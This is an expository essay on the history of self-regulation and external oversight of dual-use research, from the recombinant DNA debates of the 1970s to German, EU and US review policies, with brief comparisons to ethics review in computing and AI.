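# Self-regulation and external oversight of dual-use research and AI development

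## How governments came to require institutions to review their own research

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but its results could also cause serious harm. Experiments on dangerous pathogens are the standard example, and the development of advanced artificial intelligence raises much the same problem. In both fields, the organisation that wants to carry out a risky project usually reviews it first, through a university committee in biology or a company's own staff in AI. The US federal government requires this internal review as a condition of funding for biology research. The requirement grew out of a dispute in the 1970s over whether scientists could safely join the genes of different species.

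The dispute began in the early 1970s, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was splicing DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor objected that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put his hybrids into bacteria, but he held off anyway because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

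The decision not to go on was Berg's, and Pollack could only argue. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for most work of this kind, could turn down a grant application, but it had no rules on gene splicing by which to judge one. Today a laboratory with a similar plan would normally answer to a committee at its own university and to the agency that funds it, and work with some viruses would go through a further federal review.

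### Self-regulation, with and without the state

Berg's decision was the simplest form of self-regulation, in which people set and apply the rules for their own work. In government-imposed self-regulation, the state requires an organisation to review its own work and sets conditions for the review. External oversight is review by a body that the organisation does not appoint or pay and cannot overrule. Many arrangements, such as review by an auditor the company hires, meet only part of this definition and are at best partly external.

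The criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) proposed a detailed design for government-imposed self-regulation in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, aimed at corporate crime rather than research. In his scheme, each company writes rules to suit its circumstances, outsiders comment on them, and a regulator approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company then sets up and pays for an internal inspection group. Government inspectors mostly inspect that group rather than the factory. They check its independence and audit its toughness, partly by looking at how many violators the company has disciplined. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator, and failing to do so is a crime. Breaking the company's own approved rules is also an offence.

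The last two provisions distinguish Braithwaite's proposal from simply asking organisations to behave well. By the time he wrote, rules dating from the 1970s already required American research institutions that took federal money to keep internal review groups. The government's main penalty has been withholding that money.

### The moratorium and Asilomar

By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had inserted a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, into *E. coli*. The plasmid carried a gene that made the bacteria resistant to the antibiotic tetracycline. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to do so.

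His committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), as an open letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment: building plasmids that could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside a cell. For a wider set of experiments, which joined animal DNA to bacterial DNA, it asked only for careful thought. It conceded that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and asked the NIH director to appoint another committee to write guidelines.

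Eleven people signed, including Cohen and Boyer, so some of the signatories were delaying their own research. Nobody could enforce the request, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as universally observed and as the first in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* describes a partial precedent from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

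The international meeting the letter had called for took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), 150 people came, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 members of the press and 4 lawyers. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the research should resume under containment, with stricter containment for more hazardous work, and that some experiments were still too dangerous to attempt.

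Asilomar, often described as the great success of scientific self-regulation, succeeded for about a year. Donald Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 scientists were becoming less willing to follow the voluntary agreements, and critics in several towns were close to getting local controls or outright bans. Fredrickson was the NIH director, so he had reasons to stress the need for NIH to step in. Still, the moratorium had been easy to keep partly because everyone expected it to be short.

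### The NIH Guidelines and the first local committees

NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974. The members argued through three drafts before agreeing on a text in December 1975. Fredrickson then wanted a public hearing, which disappointed the committee's chairman, Hans Stetten, because NIH had no obligation to hold hearings on rules for its own grant holders. NIH held the hearing in February 1976 and released the guidelines on 23 June. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, as the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* notes.

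Maxine Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) describes how the system worked. The investigator first checked whether the experiment fell into one of six classes prohibited for the time being. These included work with DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, the transfer of genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, and any deliberate release of altered organisms. Every permitted experiment then received two ratings. The physical rating ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated facility with airlocks and showers. The biological rating ran from EK1 to EK3 and described how poorly the host bacterium would survive if it escaped. At EK2, only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

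Under these ratings, an experiment with unsorted fragments of primate DNA needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few institutions with P4 facilities could do such work.

Under the guidelines, institutions had to establish biohazard committees to examine equipment and facilities, certify that they met the required level, and give advice. The investigator, not the committee, estimated how dangerous an experiment was. NIH's study sections, the panels of scientists that already judged grant applications, reviewed that estimate in Bethesda.

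The scientists wanted that division. Fredrickson writes that they did not want local committees second-guessing their protocols and felt more comfortable with decisions made centrally by their peers. They soon found central decisions slow, because NIH had to approve every change to a running project in advance. NIH had also written no procedure for revising the guidelines, which barely changed for thirty months while the science advanced. A new version took effect on 2 January 1979. It exempted many experiments, lowered containment requirements for others, and began to hand discretion back to the institutions, where Fredrickson thought it belonged. On his account, the local bodies, by then known as institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), gained their larger role because central approval could not keep up, not because anyone had shown that insiders judged hazards better.

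### Citizens review the research in Cambridge

In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held hearings on recombinant DNA research and voted for a moratorium on the riskier experiments. The city then appointed a review board of local residents who did not work in the field. After hearing scientists on both sides, the board concluded in early 1977 that the work could go ahead under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards, which the city wrote into an ordinance.

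Neither university appointed the board, and neither could overrule the council, so this comes close to full external oversight. It also shows that people without specialist training could work through a technical dispute and reach a conditional approval, though they depended on rival experts to point out the hazards. The National Library of Medicine says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law. That is true of the proposals in Congress, but Cambridge did pass its own controls into law.

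Other towns held hearings, and Fredrickson feared a "Balkanization" of the research, with different rules in each place. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research. A committee of federal agencies had concluded that only a statute could extend NIH's guidelines to every laboratory in the country. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, some of which carried heavy penalties, and enthusiasm in Congress faded. The guidelines remained the national system, though they bound only recipients of NIH funding.

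### A parallel system for research on people

Congress had already required internal review in another part of medicine. It passed the National Research Act in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The act required institutions seeking federal health funding for research on human subjects to have a board to review that research. These boards are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and research ethics committees in most other countries.

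An IRB protects the people who take part in a study, but it does little to protect someone on another continent who might fall ill because somebody used a method from the published paper. The bioethicist and IRB chair David Resnik points out in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013) that IRBs lack both the mandate and the expertise to review dual-use questions, though they can refer a worrying project to an IBC.

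### From accidents to misuse

The 1976 NIH guidelines aimed to prevent accidents by keeping organisms inside the laboratory and away from the staff, although NIH's draft environmental statement did include a heading on possible deliberate misuse. Containment does not prevent people from misusing published results. Resnik lists publications that made this risk clear in the early 2000s, including a study of altered mousepox virus that suggested a way to make smallpox more virulent and a report of building poliovirus from published sequence data and mail-order materials.

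The National Research Council's report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink, took up this problem. As Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, summarise it, the report described the "dual use" risk of the life sciences and recommended ways to review "experiments of concern". The government responded in the same year by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, according to the National Academies' *The Current Governance Landscape* (2018). The board could advise but not forbid. It helped to establish the term dual-use research of concern, or DURC, for the part of the field that worried officials most. Four federal policies followed:

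- 2012: a policy on DURC that covered 15 agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, and seven categories of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible.
- 2014: a companion policy that made research institutions responsible for reviewing such work themselves.
- 2017: guidance that federal agencies should review certain projects on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before funding them.
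- 2024: a single policy for both DURC and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, which President Trump rescinded by executive order and for which the government issued a replacement in July 2026.

The National Academies' *Governance in Theory and Practice* (2018) explains how the 2014 policy worked. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, first had to notice that the work might be DURC. The institution then weighed the expected benefits against the risks and, where necessary, produced a risk mitigation plan. The biologists of 1976 had refused to let local committees judge their experiments, but under the 2014 federal policy, such committees had to judge both the experiments and what a hostile stranger might do with them.

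### Why the state delegated

The most obvious reason is cost. Braithwaite argued that no government would ever pay for enough inspectors. In 1968 the American association of securities dealers inspected 45 per cent of its members under a self-regulation scheme, while in 1969 government inspectors inspected 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association. At an Australian drug plant he visited, three inspectors from the parent company came unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one person for one day a year, with advance warning.

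Expertise is another argument for internal review. Company inspectors knew the products, had more training than their government counterparts and could ask anyone anything, whereas staff had instructions not to volunteer information to government inspectors. Members of an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) similarly know the laboratories and the people in them. Dual-use research also raises security questions, however, and Resnik points out that an IBC may have no access to information about national security threats. Its members can judge whether an experiment will make a virus more transmissible, but they may not know who would want the result.

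Braithwaite also wrote that companies may be more capable than the state of policing themselves, but are "not necessarily more willing". An internal group will stop violations that cost the firm money and some that cost it nothing, but managers will commonly ignore advice that goes much further. His examples come mostly from quality control in the drug industry, where a bad batch can hurt the manufacturer. Dual-use research is a harder case, because the investigator and the university gain from publication while most of the possible harm falls on other people. His evidence that insiders can find problems therefore applies fairly well to research, but it gives little reason to think they will act on what they find.

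Scientists also argued from principle. Resnik writes that research depends on free inquiry and open publication, and that government restrictions can hamper collaboration and invite political interference. But he adds that scientists have a vested interest in promoting their research, and that they lack the legal power to classify information or control who obtains dangerous materials. Fredrickson avoided the regulatory agencies' formal procedures for a more practical reason, which was that he thought rules set that way would adapt too slowly to new findings.

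All these reasons would have mattered less if NIH had been able to regulate. As a funding agency, it could only attach conditions to its grants and withhold money from institutions that broke them. Other federal funders could adopt the same conditions, and the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense soon did. For industry, Singer could report only an expectation that voluntary compliance would be extensive. Separate laws restrict access to some dangerous pathogens, but the government has required review of proposed experiments almost entirely through grant conditions. Gillum and colleagues note that the 2024 policy, like those before it, applied only to federally funded research, and that practitioners feared risky work would move to places with less regulation.

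The latest proposal would extend oversight through funding about as far as it can go. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft biosafety policy open for comment until 19 October 2026, would replace the old guidelines and cover all biomedical research with biohazards at any institution that takes NIH money, no matter who funds the project. The penalties would still be special conditions on a grant or the loss of the grant. Companies that take no NIH money would still not be bound by the rules, only encouraged to follow them.

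AI development started in that position. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use private money, and no public agency funds enough of their work to make internal review a condition of support. Their first review boards were therefore ordinary self-regulation, and a government that wanted to require such boards had to pass a law or negotiate a commitment. Participants at a 2018 National Academies workshop had a similar argument about private biology. One said that companies need not publish and so escape the control that comes with public grants, and others replied that many companies had adopted voluntary measures. Both claims can be true, but neither shows how good the voluntary measures are.

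### Five tests of a review

It is easier to require a committee than to find out whether it does anything. Its scrutiny may be procedural, checking that the applicant has completed the required steps and documents, or substantive, testing the risks and merits of the work with the power to change or stop it. Both kinds produce a signed, dated form, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. Five questions help to distinguish them in a university committee, a government panel or a company's safety board.

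1. Can the reviewers refuse, and have they? Pollack could only persuade Berg. The biohazard committees of 1976 could withhold a certificate for a laboratory, but the judgement of hazard belonged to others. A written power to refuse counts for something; a case in which reviewers used it, and the decision survived an annoyed manager, counts for much more. Braithwaite's rule that every overruling must go to the regulator would leave a record of exactly such cases.

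2. Do they change the work? Reviewers may demand a weakened strain, a higher level of containment, the removal of one step or a different plan for publication. The evidence is a comparison between the project as the applicant proposed it and the project as it ran. An extra training certificate in the file does not count unless somebody then does the experiment differently.

3. Would other reviewers decide alike? If a project passes at one university and fails at the next, the outcome depends partly on the address. At a workshop that Gillum and colleagues held in October 2024 with 45 biosafety professionals, scientists and compliance officers, participants expected just this from the 2024 policy: two institutions would read the same vague text and go different ways. That was a forecast by experienced people. A measurement would put identical proposals in front of several committees.

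4. Do they learn facts that the applicant did not supply? Braithwaite describes a quality manager who slipped understrength samples into the testing line to see whether his staff would report them. He also mentions a medical director who suspected that a scientist had run 10 trials out of 100 and invented the rest. The director could check how many animals had left the store and how much of the drug was gone. A committee that reads only the application has no such check, and under the 2014 policy the process began with the investigator's own view of whether the project was a concern.

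5. Can outsiders check the decision? They need the reasons as well as the result. NIH published its early records on recombinant DNA and placed them in about 600 public libraries, so a critic could see what the agency had heard and what it had done about it. The 2026 draft would make IBCs post their minutes online, with redactions. Some details of dangerous work have to stay secret, which makes this test harder to meet for the very projects where it matters most.

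People usually look first at the refusal rate, but a low rate proves little by itself. Two committees might each review 200 projects in a year and refuse none. One might have persuaded twelve investigators to adopt safer designs and seen two more drop their plans after an informal conversation, while the other approved everything without scrutiny. Clear rules can also lower the rate, since a biologist who read in 1976 that cloning the botulinum toxin gene was prohibited had no reason to propose it. And if nearly all projects are harmless, a careful committee should approve nearly all of them.

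A high refusal rate is also hard to interpret, since it may mean strict reviewers, badly prepared applicants or confusing rules. Refusal rates would not have included Berg's case, because he stopped after a colleague raised an objection he could not answer, when no review committee yet existed. To interpret a refusal rate, one also has to know how many projects applicants altered, withdrew or never submitted, and why.

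## The move from safety rules to ethics review

Under NIH's 1976 guidelines, a biologist could look up which kind of laboratory an experiment needed. In 2012, two research groups published ways to make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. People argued about whether anyone should have done the work and who should be able to read it, questions that no similar table could answer. Laboratory containment could not address the risks of a published method. In several countries, science academies, funders and universities referred such questions to ethics committees, or to new committees that worked like them.

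### From the laboratory to the knowledge

A biosafety reviewer looks at the organism, the room and the people who will handle the samples, whereas someone reviewing the same project for misuse has to consider the knowledge it will produce and what strangers could do with it years later. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, points out that people pass on knowledge easily and informally, while moving a technology out of its laboratory and turning it to military or terrorist use takes more organisation. The danger of a result therefore depends partly on the skill and equipment a misuser would need, which a description of the experiment may not mention.

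The move to ethics review also changes who reviews the research. A German medical ethics committee has at least six members. Usually one is qualified to serve as a judge, one is an expert in medical ethics and three have a background in clinical medicine. The committee also needs expertise in statistics and experimental design. This is a sensible group for deciding whether a trial treats its patients fairly, but none of its members has to know anything about weapons.

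NIH's ratings set the same condition, such as the use of a P4 laboratory, for every experiment in a class, whereas an ethics committee gives its opinion on one project. The legal force of that opinion varies. German doctors who do research on people must consult a committee under their professional code, but its opinion is only advice. For a trial under drug law, they need a positive vote before they can start, which may come from the same members.

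A committee that gives permission for a project shares responsibility for what follows, while a committee that only gives advice can leave all of it with the researcher. The bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) that ethical debate focuses too much on researchers' intentions and so overlooks harms that arise when research circulates and other people repurpose it. The flu researchers of 2012, for example, wanted to understand how a pandemic might begin, so a committee that asked mainly about their motives would have learned very little about the danger.

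### The "ethicalization" of security

In her 2016 *Security Dialogue* article *Governing dual-use knowledge*, the security scholar Dagmar Rychnovská named this development the "ethicalization" of security.

Rychnovská's account begins with fear of terrorists and of a few alarming experiments, which led governments to extend their oversight from materials and technology to knowledge. Governments can lock up dangerous materials, but they want some knowledge to circulate freely and some to stay where it is. Officials cannot sit in on every laboratory meeting, so they promote a "culture of responsibility", in which scientists learn to examine their own work for threats. Rychnovská interprets this culture as a way of policing knowledge, in which scientists change how they produce and share results to fit security concerns, and the techniques of responsible science merge with those of security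 risk management.

She concludes that the merger affects how far people can treat security expertise as a political matter, their chances of resisting it, and how science is accountable to the public. For example, members of parliament can attack a terrorist threat estimate that a ministry publishes. There is less to attack when the same estimate reaches scientists as a question on an ethics form, and a scientist who objects looks irresponsible rather than opposed to a policy.

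This interpretation draws on examples from the life sciences and does not measure how often such things happen. Moral appeals to scientists also predate the fear of terrorism. Berg's committee made one in 1974, when the worry was accidents. The thesis therefore explains how security officials came to rely on a habit scientists already had more convincingly than it explains where the habit came from.

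Other critics object that ethics teachers and committees usually describe the problem as a "dilemma" between free research and public safety. Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout accept in *From cases to capacity?* that this description helps to raise awareness, but find it much less useful for thinking about governance and politics. Salloch takes up their criticism. Many scientists feel no dilemma, so the description does not move them to act. Reviewing one dilemma after another can also distract from policy that has to be made earlier and at a higher level. And the choice is seldom between full freedom and a ban, because reviewers can ask for a safer design or a less detailed publication.

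It is unclear how much ethicists have contributed. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2026), an article in *Bioethics*, reports "scant discussion" of bioethics in connection with such research. If that is right, institutions adopted the form of ethics review well before ethicists had worked out what reviewers should think.

### Germany's advisory committees

Germany has gone furthest in treating misuse as a matter for ethics committees inside science. Britta Siegmund co-chairs the national committee on the subject. In *Militärforschung* (2026), an interview with a German science communication website, she dates the public debate to the two flu papers of 2012. Two rival proposals followed in 2014.

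The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, recommended that every research institution write ethics rules for security-relevant research and have a special committee to advise on them. They also set up a Joint Committee of senior researchers from biomedicine, social science, law and theology to help institutions do this. In 2016 the Joint Committee added that an institution could give the task to an existing ethics committee. According to Salloch, by March 2018 some institutions had created new committees and others had extended existing ones. Others were still planning, and some did not intend to review such research at all.

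The other proposal came from the German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises parliament and the federal government. Its members also wanted better education and a national code of conduct, but thought scientists should not be left to manage the problem alone. The majority called for a law that would define dual-use research of concern and require researchers to seek a national commission's opinion on it. Several members wanted to go further and require approval from a federal authority.

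The scientists' version is the one that grew. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, the Joint Committee's fifth report, count at least 122 local committees or comparable bodies, which advise more than 300 research institutions. Germans call these committees KEFs, from the German for "committees for ethics in security-relevant research". They cover a much wider range of research than the American policy of 2012, which listed 15 agents. Research is security-relevant if somebody could misuse it to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. It is "of concern" if the misuse can follow directly and could cause significant damage.

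In four surveys, the Joint Committee found that the KEFs had discussed at least 124 security-relevant cases between 2016 and 2023, an average of roughly one per KEF over the eight years. Nine of the cases, about 7 per cent, received outright negative votes.

The Joint Committee takes the small caseload as a sign that research of concern is a rare exception in universities. That may well be true, since most research could not cause harm on a large scale, but a voluntary system mainly records the cases that somebody thought to bring. The committee acknowledges in the same report that the work of the KEFs is not yet an established, continuous process in many places, and that institutions often lack the means to make the procedure visible and accepted or to keep the expertise they have gained. A KEF that sees one case in eight years will also have trouble learning to review cases well.

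The KEFs can only advise. In the preface to the report, the presidents of the Leopoldina and the DFG, Gerald Haug and Katja Becker, write that it is up to individual researchers to draw "personally justifiable conclusions in favour of or against a project". A researcher may therefore continue with a project after a negative vote. The totals do not show how many of the nine projects that received negative votes went ahead, or how many of the other 115 researchers changed their plans.

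Rychnovská's thesis fits this arrangement well. The system turns a question of national security into a matter of individual conscience on which it gives advice, and the public sees a total every few years. The DFG and the Leopoldina have kept to the principle of self-regulation. The DFG's announcement of a newer Joint Committee report is titled *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* ("Scientific self-regulation and responsibility for security", 2026).

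Politicians have become less patient, but their concern is knowledge leaking to foreign states. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Koalition will neue Regeln für Forschungs-Kooperationen mit China* (2026) reports that members of both governing parties called for binding rules after a dispute over cooperation with China at Cispa, a Helmholtz research centre. Conservative members want a law tying federal money to the protection of sensitive knowledge. Science organisations would have until the end of the year to write binding rules for cooperation with countries outside the EU, or the government would write its own. This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but a German scientist with a worrying experiment and no foreign partners would still be dealing with a KEF.

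### Does professional authority end where biosecurity begins?

Salloch uses the German dispute to make a general argument against leaving dual-use decisions to the ethics committees of science. She draws on the sociology of professions, which studies how groups such as doctors win the right to govern themselves. Her argument has five premises:

1. Society lets a profession regulate itself because its members have knowledge that outsiders lack. Their authority reaches only as far as that knowledge.
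2. Research ethics committees are part of this self-regulation, so the same limit applies to them.
3. Judging the danger of misuse takes knowledge of terrorism, biological warfare and the political situation. Committee members do not have it, they have no established link to the security agencies, and the agencies may be unable to share secrets with them.
4. Professional ethics governs how members treat their clients and society, and the profession can punish members who break the rules. The people who would misuse research are mostly outsiders, beyond its reach.
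5. Scientists have a professional interest in seeing research go ahead, and they work under pressure to publish. They may not weigh a small chance of catastrophe impartially.

She concludes that the state must share in the oversight of high-risk work. She would leave scientists responsible for teaching, for training, and for advising colleagues who are worried about their own projects. She thinks education might do more than anything else to prevent misuse, but she does not accept any of these measures as a substitute for law.

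Professional rules often concern harm that outsiders might do. Pharmacists have duties about selling poisons, even though no pharmacists' association can discipline a poisoner. Similarly, a rule against publishing a dangerous method binds the scientist who writes the paper.

The lack of expertise also seems partly fixable. An institution can appoint a security specialist or set up a separate committee as the DFG and the Leopoldina first suggested. Resnik, whom Salloch cites, also favours a dual-use or biosafety committee over an ordinary ethics committee. These changes would add expertise but would not give committees access to secret information. An intelligence service is unlikely to brief 122 local committees, but it might brief one national commission with a few vetted members, which is a good argument for the Ethics Council's main proposal.

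Haug and Becker defend self-regulation by appealing to scientific freedom. They write that science must protect itself from becoming "a political pawn", and that nobody can remove every risk without paralysing research with paperwork. Salloch, drawing on the ethicist Nicholas Evans, answers that freedom of research, taken as a good in itself, cannot easily outweigh the prevention of mass casualties. She adds that if this freedom is valuable because it helps science to progress, restricting it may do little harm, because other laboratories can often confirm a result without seeing all of its dangerous details.

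Haug and Becker could give a better reply to the premise about conflicts of interest. They describe politicians who want German institutions to revise their promises to work only for peaceful purposes and to expand research with both civilian and military uses. Salloch's worry about bias in judging risk therefore also applies to state reviewers, at least when the state wants the research.

Her argument still shows that a committee of scientists cannot settle these cases alone, mainly because it lacks secret information and shares the applicants' wish to proceed. It does not show that the state should hold a veto. A duty to consult a security-cleared outside body would meet most of her objections, although researchers could still ignore its advice.

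### Ethics as a condition of European money

The European Union attaches ethics review to its research grants, which gives the reviewers more power than a KEF has. In Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020, applicants filled in an ethics self-assessment that covered human subjects, animals, personal data and possible misuse of the results. Experts screened the proposals that the European Commission meant to fund and could add requirements to the grant agreement. The successor programme, Horizon Europe, also has an ethics appraisal, and the Commission must reject or terminate a project that it finds ethically unacceptable. Applicants who do not accept the conditions can still look for money elsewhere.

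Leese, Lidén and Nikolova (2019), in *Putting critique to work*, examined what this mandatory review can do in EU security research, which produces technology such as surveillance and border systems. They saw an opportunity for critics, because an ethicist inside a project can raise objections about a particular device with the engineers building it while they are still making choices. Their own experience of such work was less encouraging. In *A Fool's Errand?* they describe trouble with power, communication and conflicting interests, and warn that ethics experts can end up "legitimizing projects through their very participation" without any real impact. This is testimony from a few insiders rather than a count of projects, but they had reason to believe in the work. It also shows why a contractual power may not be enough, since a funder can easily enforce the requirement that a project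 have an ethicist without learning whether anyone listened to them.

### The WHO framework and the gaps in practice

In 2022 the World Health Organization published its Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences, which covers accidents and misuse together and makes ethics one of its main components. WHO addressed this non-binding guidance to countries and urged them to involve governments, scientific bodies, funders and others.

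Guraiib, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Oversight of Dual-Use Research*, examined whether national ethics committees had begun overseeing dual-use research. These committees, such as the German Ethics Council, advise a whole country and do not normally review single projects for a university. The researchers searched WHO's database of national committees and the committees' websites, and wrote to authors for further documents. They found that national committees had helped guide policy or assess dual-use risks in only a limited number of countries. Those countries recommended a coordinated national system that would use the ethics committee as one source of expertise among several.

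*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026), an article in *Research Ethics*, judges current practice more harshly. It shares the common view that researchers, universities, funders, journals, governments and international bodies all have duties, but argues that few of them, if any, are fulfilling those duties, and that experts do not even agree on which research is of concern. It argues that much dual-use research as now practised "may be unethical", even if nobody involved intends harm.

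The article illustrates the mechanism with an invented case. A virologist called Lin wants to make a bird flu strain more transmissible and reports the risks honestly to the university's biosafety committee. The committee is short of time and has no training in dual-use questions, so it approves the plan without asking an outside expert. Lin takes the approval as a sign that the worry was exaggerated. The review has made things worse, because the only person who saw the danger has stopped thinking about it.

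The article bases its general conclusion on a survey of earlier publications, which report, among other things, that many researchers have never heard of the problem, that few universities have a suitable committee and that few journal editors have experience with it. Together, these findings make a believable case that coverage is thin. The article is less careful when it treats every proposal for reform as an admission that present risks are unacceptable, since people also propose improvements to things that work tolerably well. It also recommends several layers of review because any one of them may fail, yet elsewhere it treats a single failure as enough to undermine the whole system. If the layers work as intended, the funder and the journal should still have a chance to catch a bad decision by Lin's committee.

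### What American ethics boards must leave out

In the United States, federal rules keep institutional review boards (IRBs) from considering how research results might later be misused, though nearly every research university already has an IRB and it would be the obvious ethics committee for the task. The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on human subjects, lists its approval criteria in 45 CFR 46.111. Paragraph (a)(2) requires an IRB to check that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that may result. Under the same paragraph, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility.

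An IRB may therefore count the value of new knowledge in a study's favour, but may not count against it the harm that people could later do with that knowledge. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example, which suggests that the limit has the sensible purpose of stopping board members from blocking a study of drug use or policing because they dislike the laws its findings might support. Resnik accepts the limit on similar grounds and, as Salloch quotes him, wants legislators and administrators to resolve "broader social or political issues".

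The exclusion matters less than it might because IRBs do not review most of the research that is dangerous. They do not review a virologist's experiments on ferrets or, in many cases, a computer scientist's work training a model on public data. Computing, unlike biology, had no tradition of biosafety committees to fall back on.

### Computing builds its own ethics review

Researchers at Stanford University designed a review for this gap, described in *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues, 2021). The university's institute for human-centred AI agreed not to release grant money until applicants had completed it. Each team wrote a short statement about its project's risks to society and to groups within it, and how it would reduce them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statement. If the panel was not satisfied, it sent the team questions or suggestions,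 and the team revised its plans.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve the people affected, dual use, and whether the data were representative. The reviewers spent much of their time on harms that might result from using a system as its designers intended, not only on misuse by hostile outsiders.

Afterwards, 58 per cent of the researchers who answered a survey said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. Very few ethics committees have published comparable evidence on whether reviewers change the work, but the 58 per cent figure is a weak measurement. With 26 answers, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 37 to 77 per cent. The researchers were also describing their own conduct to colleagues who ran the scheme, and "influenced"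 could mean a new dataset or an extra paragraph. A stronger test would compare each proposal with the project the team carried out.

The design's one clear advantage over the IRB is that it focuses mainly on harm to society, and does so before funding is released, when a team can still change direction easily. Stanford has since extended the review to other grant programmes. However, the reviewers are still colleagues at the same university, and they have no authority over work that other funders support.

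Machine-learning conferences began with finished papers, at the end of the research process. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harm to society. It also recruited ethics reviewers for papers that raised concerns. Around the same time, companies were experimenting with their own ethics boards. The next year, NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in which authors answer questions about their paper, including whether they have discussed its potential negative effects on society. In 2023, it published a code of ethics.

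Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS advise the programme chairs, who can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Rejection matters because careers in the field depend on acceptance at a few conferences. But by then the researchers have built the system, and often they have already posted the paper online. An author who is determined to release a harmful tool can still do so and loses only a conference publication. The ethics reviewers also see only a small share of submissions, because a paper normally reaches them only if a technical reviewer, who is busy checking the mathematics and experiments, flags a problem.

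## What triggers a review, and who decides that it applies

Before a review board can judge a project, somebody has to decide that the project needs review. That person usually works for the organisation that wants to carry it out, and their decision depends largely on the rule they have to apply. The American policies of 2012 and 2014 on dual-use biology started from a list of dangerous organisms. The policy of July 2026 starts from harmful outcomes, whatever the organism. AI developers test whether their models have reached a level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold.

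### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) covered a project only if it used one of 15 listed agents or toxins and its researchers aimed for, or had reason to anticipate, at least one of seven listed effects, such as greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, or the ability to infect new hosts. A covered project counted as dual use research of concern (DURC) only if reviewers also found that someone could directly misapply its results to pose a significant threat.

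Separate federal rules already controlled who could possess any of the 15 organisms, so a university knew which of its laboratories held them. An administrator with no training in biology could check this part. Checking for the seven effects required predicting what the research might produce, but only those few laboratories had to do it.

Before extending this system to research institutions in 2014, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public whether to widen it. Its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) records 18 comments. Eleven commenters favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven favoured a wider one. Eight warned that widening it would hurt research, though one institution that already reviewed all its recombinant DNA work for dual-use risk expected no extra burden. One commenter proposed dropping the list of organisms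 and reviewing any research that might produce one of the seven effects. The office kept the list because reviewing dual-use research would be new to many institutions and they needed a "well-defined subset" to start with.

A list is easy to apply and spares most biologists a review, but it misses anything its writers did not think of. The 15 agents included neither coronaviruses nor mousepox, even though a mousepox study had helped to raise the alarm about misuse. The 2014 policy also exempted some officially recognised weakened strains of the listed agents. A laboratory could therefore develop a method in one of these strains without triggering a review, even if the same method would work in the dangerous strain.

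### From organisms to outcomes

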